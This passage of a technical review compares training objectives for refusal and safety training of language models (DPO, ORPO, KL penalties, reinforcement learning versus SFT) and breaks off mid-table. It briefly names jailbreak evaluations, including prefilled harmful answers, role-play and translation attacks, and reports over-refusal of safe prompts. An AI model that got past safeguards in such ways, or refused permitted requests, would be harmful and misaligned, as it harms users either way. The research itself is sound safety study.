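Developers first optimized this objective with reinforcement learning, which needs a reward model and a steady supply of fresh replies to score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a much simpler loss from the same objective:

1. Reweight the reference model's probabilities by reward, so that p\*(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one.
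2. Take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β ln(p\*(y)/p_ref(y)) + β ln Z.
3. Put this expression into the objective in place of r(y). The p_ref terms cancel and leave β ln Z − β D(p‖p\*). Since Z does not depend on p, and the divergence is zero only when p equals p\*, the best possible model is p\*.
4. Nobody knows r, but people or models can compare two replies. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of such comparisons, puts the probability that a rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻ at σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
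5. Replace both rewards with the expression from step 2. The term β ln Z appears twice and cancels. Without this cancellation the method would be impractical, because Z is a sum over every possible reply.
6. Write p, the model in training, in place of p\*, and choose its weights so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible.

The result is the DPO loss:

L = −ln σ( β [ ln(p(y⁺)/p_ref(y⁺)) − ln(p(y⁻)/p_ref(y⁻)) ] )

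In refusal training, the preferred reply y⁺ is usually a refusal and the rejected reply y⁻ a harmful answer. Training on each pair requires only the probability of each reply under the trained model and under the frozen one.

The reference model is usually the model produced by SFT. When the preference pairs come from another source, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference on the preferred replies, so that it resembles that source. Either way, the anchor keeps the model close to its state after SFT, which preserves any damage SFT has done to its skills.

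### What β controls

Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request 10% of the time and answers it 90% of the time, and the refusal has a reward one point higher. By the formula for p\*, the odds of refusing grow by a factor of e^(1/β):

| β | Odds of refusing grow by a factor of | Refusals at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

In this example, a strong anchor leaves the model answering most of the time, even though the reward favours refusal.

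β has a less direct effect in DPO, because the loss has no divergence term to multiply. Call the bracket in the loss m, for margin. The size of the update on a pair is proportional to β · σ(−βm), so it shrinks as the margin grows. For σ(−βm) to fall from its starting value of 0.5 to 0.05, the margin has to reach about 29 when β is 0.1, but only about 6 when β is 0.5. A small β therefore lets the model move much further before a pair stops influencing it. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

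When raters disagree, the loss also has a minimum at a finite margin. If 90% of them prefer y⁺, that margin is m = ln(0.9/0.1)/β, or about 22 when β is 0.1. Refusal data rarely contain such disagreement, since raters prefer the refusal in every comparison with a harmful answer. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, and β slows the model's drift from the original but doesn't limit it.

### ORPO has no reference model

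Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, removed the reference model altogether. They had noticed a side effect of SFT. When they fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on only the preferred replies in a dataset, the rejected replies became more likely as well, because nothing in the loss penalized them. ORPO keeps the SFT loss on the preferred reply and adds a term that pushes the two replies apart:

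L = L_SFT(y⁺) − λ · ln σ( ln( odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻) ) )

Here odds(y) = P(y)/(1 − P(y)), where P(y) is the geometric mean of the reply's token probabilities, so a long reply does not count as improbable merely for being long. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.25 in the main experiments.

*RainbowPO* (2024), a framework that combines several preference methods, treats the SFT term as ORPO's form of regularization. But that term ties the model to the preferred replies in the dataset, which may be quite unlike what the model wrote before. The difference is small if the model wrote those replies itself, but if another model wrote them, ORPO should carry the same risk as SFT on unfamiliar text.

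Hong and colleagues showed that preference training can work without a reference model. The small base model Phi-2 won 71.8% of its AlpacaEval comparisons after ORPO and 50.6% after SFT followed by DPO. But Phi-2 had few assistant skills to lose, so the result does not show whether ORPO protects the abilities of a model already trained as an assistant.

### A lower loss with fewer of the preferred refusals

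The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two replies. It can fall while the refusal in the training data becomes less likely, as in this invented case:

| | Preferred refusal | Rejected answer | All other replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| After training | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

The two log ratios are ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ −0.69 and ln(0.01/0.3) ≈ −3.40, so the margin is about 2.71. With β = 0.1, the loss is −ln σ(0.271) ≈ 0.567. It was ln 2 ≈ 0.693 at the start, when the two models were identical. Training has reduced the loss, but the model is now half as likely to give the refusal the developer wanted.

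The share of other replies rose from 0.50 to 0.89, and whether the model has become safer depends on what those replies are. They could be reworded refusals or reworded harmful answers, and the loss is 0.567 in both cases.

It is also 0.567 regardless of how far the model has moved. If the other replies keep their relative proportions, the divergence D(p‖p_ref) is about 0.41. If the whole increase of 0.39 goes to one reply that the reference model gave once in a thousand tries, the divergence is about 2.23. The original objective would penalize the second outcome more than five times as heavily.

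ORPO blocks the change in this example even though it has no reference model, while the method with one allows it. If each reply is a single token, so that averaging over length changes nothing, ORPO's odds-ratio term falls from 0.999 to 0.087. But its SFT term rises from 1.609 to 2.303, because the preferred refusal has become less likely. With λ = 0.1, the total loss rises from 1.71 to 2.31, so training would push the model back.

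### Likelihood displacement

This effect is common in real training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement, meaning that the preferred replies become less likely on average even though the loss falls. They call it benign if the probability shifts to equally good replies and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiments used one prompt and two one-word replies. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as lowercase "yes" became more likely. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

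A model scores each token by taking the dot product of the token's vector with the model's final activations. A DPO step that trains the model to prefer "No" over "Never" shifts those activations along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Because the two words have similar meanings, the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share, including the negation.

Suppose the vectors are (1, 0.2) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −0.5) for "Yes". The difference between the first two is (0, −0.8). A shift in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −0.8, of "No" by −0.16 and of "Yes" by +0.4, each multiplied by the size of the step. "Never" falls furthest, so the loss improves, but "Yes" gains the most. (Real training also adjusts the token vectors, which this example ignores.)

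For longer replies, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES:

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's final activations over the tokens of the preferred and rejected replies. Among models trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, those trained on higher-scoring groups always showed more displacement. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict displacement.

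They then tested refusal training. For each harmful request in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, they had a model write two replies and marked refusals as preferred over answers. The models already refused most of these requests, so for more than 70% of them both replies were refusals, and they used a general reward model to pick the preferred one. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell even though the data rewarded only refusal and contained no helpfulness examples that could have pulled the models towards answering.

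Three changes to the procedure prevented the drop. Razin and colleagues added an SFT term to the DPO loss, a safeguard that ORPO already includes. They also used human-labelled pairs from a variety of models. The third change was to keep only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, most of which paired a refusal with an answer. This filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did.

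These results complicate the advice to train models on their own text. SFT on a model's own refusals appears to do less damage because they resemble what the model already writes, but two refusals from the same model may be too alike for DPO to separate safely. DPO on a model's own text therefore needs a clear contrast between the preferred and rejected replies.

A fall in the preferred reply's probability can also be desirable. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, show that when a dataset lacks the best reply, DPO can raise that reply's probability while lowering those of both replies in the dataset, if the model represents the replies in related ways. For refusals, this could be an advantage over SFT, which trains the model to reproduce one exact wording. DPO lets the model refuse in other words, provided that the displaced probability goes to refusals.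 That apparently did not always happen in the experiments of Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*. When a reply already began with harmful text, DPO left the refusals in the training data less likely than they had been in the original model. Starting replies with harmful text was also a more effective attack on their DPO models than on their SFT models.

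### Distance from the reference outside the training pairs

The derivation of DPO suggests that its solution should stay as close to the reference model as the solution of the original objective. For reinforcement learning, a short argument gives a limit. The best model must do at least as well on the objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. Its divergence can therefore be no larger than its gain in average reward divided by β. If all rewards lie between −R and R, then

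D(p‖p_ref) ≤ 2R/β

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20. Song and colleagues prove this bound for reinforcement learning and show that DPO has no equivalent bound.

In their counterexample, there are three possible replies and the reference model never gives the third, so the training pairs contain only the first two. DPO can fit these pairs almost perfectly and still leave both replies slightly too unlikely. The missing probability then goes to the third reply, which makes the divergence from the reference model infinite. The DPO loss does not prevent this, because halving the probabilities of both replies in a pair leaves the loss unchanged (the factor of one half cancels). A real language model gives every reply some probability, so its divergence stays finite, but it can still become very large.

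The two methods would give the same result if DPO matched the right ratio p/p_ref for every possible reply, but it is trained only on the replies in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls generalization beyond those replies the central risk of preference methods, since training can push a model into regions that the preference data do not cover. Reward models have the same weakness, but a penalty on newly generated replies can still limit how far the model moves.

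Song and colleagues tested such a penalty in a method they call HyPO. It uses the DPO loss on the stored pairs, has the model write new replies during training, and penalizes the reverse KL divergence on those. The new replies need no labels. On a summarization task, with results averaged over three runs, HyPO stayed closer to the reference and produced better summaries, as judged by GPT-4:

| Model | Method | KL from reference | Win rate |
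|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

The effect on general capability was much less clear. Song and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general conversations. Its MT-Bench score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO but only to 8.09 with HyPO. Its GSM8K score fell from 74.9% to 73.6% with DPO and to 73.8% with HyPO, and its MMLU score barely changed with either method. They trained only the last four layers of this model, so there was probably little damage for the penalty to prevent. None of this training concerned refusals, so the results support the KL penalty in general rather than its value for safety training.

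### Safety lost while learning other tasks

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares six training objectives, including SFT, DPO, ORPO and SFT with an explicit KL penalty. The study starts with models that already refuse harmful requests, trains them on tasks such as mathematics and law, and measures how much safety they lose. Because it doesn't measure how much ability models lose during safety training, a method that performs well in the study may not preserve ability.

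The two remaining objectives are variants of SFT. Conditional fine-tuning puts a control token such as "safe" before each prompt. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to some of the training prompts, so that the model associates that behaviour with the request. All runs used LoRA with the same settings and between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens of training data. The safety tests used StrongREJECT requests under five simple jailbreaks, such as role-play and translation into Zulu.

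Models trained with the six objectives had similar attack success rates (ASRs) up to 50,000 tokens. The rates diverged at 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, where the SFT and DPO models became more vulnerable as they learned the task, and ORPO ended up with the lowest ASR. At 800,000 tokens of GSM8K data, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 8.7% with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting. But it solved only 60.0% of the math problems with ORPO, compared with 73.5% with inoculation prompting. ORPO's apparent protection may come partly from teaching the model less.

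The averages over all amounts of training are less favourable to the anchor. For the same Llama model, the mean attack success rates in percent were:

| Objective | GSM8K | Engineering questions | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
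| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |

On the last three datasets, no two objectives differ by more than 1.6 points, and the margins of error are 1.7 to 1.9 points. The objectives differ more clearly on GSM8K, but there the KL penalty has the highest attack success rate and SFT the second lowest. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that KL regularization substantially limits vulnerability, even if averaging hides differences that appear only in the longest runs.

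The setup also favoured ORPO. Vennemeyer and colleagues used unsafe replies as the rejected examples for DPO and ORPO, so both received some safety training, while SFT and the KL runs received none. DPO gained little from this advantage, which suggests that ORPO's SFT term helped. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, so a divergence of 10 would have added just 0.01 to the loss. The printed DPO formula also has no reference model, and the printed KL term has a sign that would reward divergence. These may be misprints, but if the code matched them, the experiment tested neither anchor to the original model.

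The best evidence for the penalty comes from another test in the same study, in which Vennemeyer and colleagues asked the models questions that probe for narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic attitudes. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting made such answers more common. The KL penalty and ORPO produced no statistically significant change at any amount of training. The penalty may therefore have prevented a broad change in behaviour, although ORPO had the same result without a reference model.

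### Whether the anchor is too weak or too strong

The main argument for an anchor is that rewards and preference labels are imperfect measures of what developers want. Lambert explains that optimizing them too hard can therefore make the model worse, so some form of regularization is needed. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty for moving away from the original model keeps the model near the kinds of reply on which the reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers. A model that always gives the same refusal is an example of such a collapse.

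DPO's version of the anchor is often too weak to provide this protection. Sun and colleagues used DPO in the run that lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's IFEval score by 26 points. Loosening the anchor further may reduce capability more. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* builds on a method that divides training into stages and updates the reference model between them, so the model can drift further from the original with each stage. Llama-3-8B scored lower on MMLU after this training than after standard DPO, as expected if a looser anchor reduces capability, but the paper's method also changes the order of the examples.

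The opposite complaint is that the anchor preserves unsafe behaviour. In the formula for p\*, a harmful answer with some probability under the reference model keeps some probability at the optimum, unless its reward is minus infinity. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, give every unsafe reply a reward of minus infinity and show that this is equivalent to running DPO on edited data. If raters preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, SafeDPO swaps the two, and if both replies are unsafe, it discards the pair. An optional margin Δ in the loss strengthens the separation between safe and unsafe replies. SafeDPO keeps the reference model, so in theory the anchor still governs the choice among safe replies.

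A model trained with SafeDPO gave no harmful replies to the unsafe prompts in XSTest, while one trained with standard DPO to prefer the less harmful reply gave them 18.5% of the time. The SafeDPO model also refused 12.4% of the safe prompts, compared with 4% for the standard DPO model. The two methods used different preference labels and also treated unsafe replies differently, so the anchor cannot account for the whole gap.

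Zhao and colleagues, whose DPO models had become less likely to give the intended refusals, provide more direct evidence that safety requires moving away from the original model. They compared several methods on attacks in which the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and the model continues it. The methods that moved the model's predictions furthest from the original on harmful requests were generally the most robust. They conclude that stronger robustness requires a larger departure from the unaligned model. The correlation covers only a few methods, which also differ in other ways, but it is consistent with the purpose of refusal training, which is to substantially change how the model responds to harmful requests.

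The same experiments show that a small change on harmful requests does not guarantee a small loss of ability. In the next table, weighted DOOR is Zhao and colleagues' own method, which combines SFT on refusals with a penalty on harmful answers and gives extra weight to tokens that turn a reply into a refusal. SFT and weighted DOOR both moved the model further on harmful requests than DPO did. All three runs also included ordinary examples, with four times the weight of the safety loss. The figures are for Gemma-2-2B, in percent:

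| | ASR when the attacker starts the answer | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.6 | 53.6 |
| DPO | 6.0 | 47.8 |
| SFT | 1.0 | 51.3 |
| Weighted DOOR | 0.5 | 50.7 |

DPO stayed closest to the original model on harmful requests, but it lost 5.8 points on HellaSwag. SFT lost 2.3 points and was safer. On Llama-3-8B, DPO and SFT each lost 1.3 points, and SFT was again safer.

Part of the problem is that DPO compares the model with its reference, the original model, only on the requests in the training pairs. When every pair concerns a harmful request, the loss covers only requests where the developer wants the model to change, and not the cooking and algebra questions where it should stay the same. A KL penalty on harmless requests would address that directly, and in a small test by Lee and colleagues, such a penalty improved both reasoning and safety. Reinforcement learning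 experiments that remove the KL term, and methods that replace it with a projection of the weight update, test whether a penalty is needed at all.

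## Training on the model's own outputs

A KL penalty matters less than where the training text comes from. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, and Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained language models by reinforcement learning without a penalty for diverging from the original model. In most of their experiments, the models kept nearly all their other abilities, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same prompts did much more damage. Both studies conclude that reinforcement learning does less damage because the model learns from replies it has just written. Neither study trained a model to refuse, so this explanation still needs to be tested on safety training.

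### Sample, score, reweight

The usual form of reinforcement learning for language models is policy-gradient training ("policy" is the field's word for a model that chooses what to do). Each round has three steps:

1. The model writes several replies to a prompt, using its current weights.
2. A program or another model gives each reply a reward.
3. An update makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

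In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common version, the weight on reply i in a group of G replies is its advantage,

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

where R_i is its reward, and the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/G) Σ A_i · ln p_θ(y_i | x)

Apart from the factor A_i, this is the SFT loss applied to the model's own fresh replies. Practical versions also cap how much one update can change a token's probability, and usually include a KL anchor.

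Suppose the model writes four replies to a harmful request: one refusal, with reward 1, and three harmful answers, with reward 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the refusal gets an advantage of 1.73 and each harmful answer gets −0.58. If all four replies are refusals, the advantages are all zero and the prompt contributes no update. SFT keeps pushing the model towards the wording of the refusals in its training data even when the model already refuses every time.

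Training on the model's own outputs also makes reinforcement learning slow to start. The model learns from a group of sampled answers only if their rewards differ. When the model refuses 30% of the time, 75% of groups of four contain both a refusal and a harmful answer. At a refusal rate of 1%, only 4% of groups do, so the computing time spent on the other 96% is wasted.

### How far the model has to move

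Take a model that gives an acceptable refusal to some request with probability 0.3, spread over many wordings, and a harmful answer otherwise. The simplest way to make it safe is to keep only the acceptable refusals and renormalize, dividing their probabilities by 0.3 so that they add up to one. Each surviving reply is then 1/0.3 times as likely as before, so

D(new‖original) = ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.2

Now suppose the training data contain one stock refusal, which the original model gave with probability 0.001, and training makes the model give it every time. The divergence is ln(1/0.001) ≈ 6.9. Both models are perfectly safe on this request. Lee and colleagues' formula splits the second model's divergence into the 1.2 that safety requires and the extra 5.7 that comes from matching a particular wording.

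Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions over acceptable replies, the renormalized one is closest to the original in this direction. They then show that policy-gradient training with a reward of 0 or 1 can be seen as repeatedly discarding the model's bad replies and fitting the model to the rest. Under certain conditions, this process ends at the closest model that always earns the reward.

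Those conditions require the set of models that training can reach to have a particular geometry, which neural networks generally lack. They also require each fit to be nearly exact, whereas a real update is one small step. Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model down to a few refusals, because replies the model already favours appear more often in the samples and so are reinforced more. It is still unlikely to settle on a sentence that the model would write once in a thousand tries, because that sentence would rarely appear in the samples.

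### Forgetting and KL divergence in *RL's Razor*

Shenfeld and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to compare GRPO with SFT on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also compared the methods on teaching a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. They measured the language model's forgetting with six unrelated tests, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval.

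Researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and drew each method's best trade-off curve between performance on the new task and scores on old tests, a fair comparison that most safety studies lack. As the models improved at the new task, their old test scores stayed almost level with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. The drop was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss on the old tests.

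To find out why, the researchers needed far more training runs than was practical with language models, so they ran a toy version of the experiment with a small network. They first trained it to label pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even number and any odd digit for an odd one. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. In one SFT run, the training data labelled every even number "0" and every odd number "1", much as a refusal dataset might answer every harmful request with the same sentence. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded any label of the right parity.

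Across about 500 runs per method, the KL divergence from the original network, computed on the new task, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, meaning that a fitted curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning and SFT with two different labellings all fell on the same curve. In the language models the R² was lower, at 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in estimating both the divergence and forgetting.

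Two further experiments suggest that how much a model forgets depends on its final state, not on the algorithm used to reach it. In the first, SFT on the toy task used labels calculated to give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence, and the model forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. In the second, a network trained by SFT on the outputs of a reinforcement-learning-trained network matched that network on both tasks.

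Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary SFT in two ways, since it uses the model's own replies and also learns from bad ones. A four-way test on the chemistry questions separated the two:

| | Replies collected in advance | Fresh replies from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies only | SFT | 1–0 REINFORCE |
| Good and bad replies | SimPO | GRPO |

1–0 REINFORCE amounts to SFT on whichever of the model's latest answers are correct. SimPO is a preference method that, unlike DPO, has no reference model in its loss to tie training to the original model. 1–0 REINFORCE behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT, so the difference came from training on the model's latest answers rather than from including incorrect ones. But because SimPO has no reference model and its incorrect answers came from an external model, the test doesn't show that DPO would forget as much when trained on pairs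 from the model itself.

### Rejected predictors and the direction of the divergence

In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues also tried to predict forgetting from other measures of change:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, D(original‖new) | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, D(new‖original) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
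| Change in activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Squared (L2) distance between outputs | 0.56 |

The amount the weights change only weakly predicts how much a model forgets, which is a reason not to judge a safety method by how little it alters the network. In some runs the weights changed a lot and the model forgot little, while in others the reverse happened. Earlier work had suggested that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it changes only a few weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced these sparse changes to a number format too coarse to register small updates. When they used a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

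The theorem shows that reinforcement learning favors solutions with a small reverse KL divergence, but the forward KL was the best predictor of forgetting, so the theorem does not strictly explain the result. This difference may matter little in practice, since the reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well.

The refusal example also suggests that the two directions often agree. The forward KL becomes infinite if the new model never gives a reply that the original sometimes gave, so let both trained models keep 1% of their probability for other replies:

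| | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable refusals keep their proportions | 1.14 | 2.62 |
| One stock refusal takes over | 6.78 | 4.59 |

The first model does better on both measures. Among all distributions that put 99% on acceptable replies, the one that preserves their proportions has the lowest divergence in both directions. A real network cannot adjust each reply separately, so the model with the lowest divergence in one direction may not have the lowest in the other.

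Neither direction explains why a shift on one task should harm another, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanism for this. They do show that, in the toy network, the training steps with the largest KL change on the digits also pointed most strongly in the direction that harms clothing recognition. This correlation links the damage to particular steps but does not establish its cause.

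### Is it the penalty or the fresh data?

Chen and colleagues trained each of four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They then measured each model's average drop in performance on tasks it had not been trained on, including MATH and two safety tests. The study therefore measured safety as an ability the models could lose and did not train them for it.

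SFT on replies from a 70-billion-parameter model lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores on other tasks by 27.8 points after training on IFEval, 38.5 after MMLU and 36.4 after Countdown. GRPO lowered them by 3.4 points after IFEval and did not lower them after MMLU or Countdown. GRPO also improved performance on Countdown itself more than SFT did, by 60.4 points compared with 25.5. On IFEval there was a trade-off, because SFT gained 25.2 points and GRPO only 18.4.

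Some of these losses may be changes of habit rather than lost ability. The Llama model's win rate on the AlpacaEval conversation test fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same task. The SFT model would get the same score whether it had forgotten how to converse or had only learned to treat every message as an arithmetic puzzle.

GRPO normally includes a KL penalty, so Chen and colleagues ran it with a coefficient of 0.05 and again with no penalty. Gains and losses were similar except in the Llama models trained on IFEval. They also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare replies within a group as GRPO does. Models trained with it usually learned less but forgot little, which again suggests that training on fresh replies limits forgetting.

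This seems to contradict the textbook argument that SFT should preserve more than reinforcement learning with a KL anchor. SFT minimizes D(target‖model), which penalizes a model for leaving out anything the target would do. Reinforcement learning with a KL anchor minimizes D(model‖target), which lets a model abandon some behaviours and concentrate on others. In both cases, the target is an ideal, not the original model.

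Chen and colleagues used a simulation to show that the argument holds only for a very simple model. They represented old and new abilities as two bell curves. A model with a single bell curve had to move away from the old abilities to reach the new ones, and SFT preserved slightly more of the old abilities than reinforcement learning did. A model with two curves could keep one in place and move the other. Reinforcement learning did this, while SFT shifted probability away from the old curve, reducing that curve's overlap with the old abilities by 0.12. When the new target was further away, reinforcement learning caused forgetting too. The same could happen in safety training if the model almost never refuses, because it could start far from the target behavior.

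### Stale replies and the limits of the KL explanation

The ideal labels in the toy task of *RL's Razor* amount to the network's own predictions with the wrong ones removed and the rest scaled up. Developers can approximate this with a language model by sampling several answers to each prompt from the original model, keeping the correct ones and running SFT on them. If the KL explanation is complete, the model should forget very little.

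Chen and colleagues ran exactly this experiment, with five replies per prompt, and the models forgot a great deal. The table gives the average points lost on other tasks, with the forward KL divergence on the trained task in brackets:

| | Countdown | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, SFT on a larger model's replies | 24.2 (1,254.7) | 28.9 (48.4) | 26.2 (61.1) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SFT on its own original replies | 25.3 (796.7) | 34.6 (39.3) | 6.9 (52.4) |
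| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | −0.6 (70.6) | 0.3 (4.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, SFT on a larger model's replies | 29.5 (846.6) | 11.9 (9.2) | 6.2 (47.8) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, SFT on its own original replies | 19.5 (896.1) | 14.0 (3.0) | 3.0 (25.0) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 0.9 (34.9) | 0.5 (0.4) | 0.6 (1.5) |

The likely reason is that five stored replies poorly represent everything the model might have written. The toy task had only ten possible labels, so a sample could represent the whole distribution. With full sentences, the model can lower its SFT loss by memorizing the stored replies, and it then drifts far from the distribution they came from.

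Generating new data during training largely fixes this. Chen and colleagues had two Qwen models write new replies at the start of each epoch (one pass through the prompts) and ran SFT on the correct ones. Accuracy on the trained task matched or exceeded that of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. This method takes less compute than reinforcement learning, which needs new replies at every step. SFT on replies saved from a reinforcement learning run also did well, causing only slightly more forgetting than the run itself.

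GRPO has the smallest divergence and the smallest loss in every column of the table, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. The other results fit that prediction less well. After MMLU training, both models lost more when trained on their own replies than on the larger model's, even though they diverged less. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and loss was only 0.52, so a straight line accounts for about 27% of the variation. This may be partly because divergences from different tasks aren't comparable. Qwen lost 0.9 points at a divergence of 34.9 on Countdown, but 14.0 points at a divergence of 3.0 on MMLU.

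The evidence that fresh replies help is therefore stronger than the evidence that KL divergence is the reason. Developers who want to keep a model's abilities can train on fresh replies without knowing whether KL divergence explains the benefit.

### Reinforcement learning on refusals

Refusal training differs from these tasks in two ways that could weaken the benefit. A program can't check a refusal the way it checks a sum, so the reward comes from another model's judgement. A developer may also want to change the model's responses to harmful requests by a large amount.

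Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, trained two reasoning models on the harmful requests in STAR-1. The SFT runs used STAR-1's written replies. The reinforcement learning runs used only its prompts, and a general reward model scored the replies the reasoning models wrote. For comparison, *Beyond SFT* also includes SFT runs on SafeChain and R2D-R1, and runs on R2D-R1 with CPO, a preference method. AttaQ and AIR-Bench are safety tests scored from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. In the next table, reasoning is the average score on GPQA, MATH500 and two years of AIME, in percent.

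| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: AttaQ / AIR-Bench | Reasoning | Qwen3-8B: AttaQ / AIR-Bench | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.37 / 0.26 | 54.5 | 0.73 / 0.40 | 67.7 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 / 0.41 | 50.6 | 0.75 / 0.43 | 59.9 |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 0.59 / 0.41 | 52.0 | 0.79 / 0.55 | 64.9 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 / 0.25 | 52.7 | 0.49 / 0.29 | 64.7 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 / 0.59 | 54.5 | 0.78 / 0.51 | 68.1 |
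| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 / 0.66 | 55.9 | 0.81 / 0.58 | 68.5 |

Reinforcement learning produced the safest model in both families, with the highest average reasoning score. But its reasoning lead over the best SFT run was small, at 1.4 points for one model and 0.4 for the other. SFT on STAR-1 did not lower the average reasoning score. On GPQA, Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher after SFT on STAR-1 (59.8%) than after reinforcement learning (58.3%). The choice of SFT dataset mattered much more than the choice between good SFT and reinforcement learning.

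Jia and colleagues offer an explanation based on words such as "wait" and "hmm", where a reasoning model may change course. They measured the model's uncertainty about the next token at those points. On AIME problems, it was 3.12 bits for the original DeepSeek model, 3.00 after reinforcement learning and 2.73 after SFT on STAR-1, which they take as a sign that SFT restricts the search for solutions. Yet the SFT model scored 46.9% on the same test and the original 46.3%, so the lower uncertainty did not visibly hurt accuracy.

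Reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage in not needing text that suits the model. SFT on the STAR-1 replies, which come from DeepSeek-R1, raised the DeepSeek model's AttaQ score by 0.39, but it raised the score of Granite-4.0-Tiny, an IBM model with a different design, by only 0.02. Reinforcement learning raised Granite's score by more than 0.05. These runs also included a KL penalty, so they do not isolate the effect of fresh replies. The tests included no deliberate jailbreaks.

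### Plain reinforcement learning and SAVeR²

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test. They compared *SAVeR²*, their method for making reasoning models safe, with SFT on STAR-1 and with two plain forms of reinforcement learning, GRPO and the older PPO, whose only reward depended on whether the reply was judged safe. They used DeepSeek-R1 distillations of three sizes. In this table, safety is the average of six scores for safe replies, some of them under jailbreaks. It excludes two scores that depend on whether the model's reasoning identifies the danger. Ability is the average of five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

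| | 1.5B: safety | Ability | 7B: safety | Ability | 14B: safety | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.8 | 45.9 | 49.3 | 65.5 | 66.9 | 73.3 |
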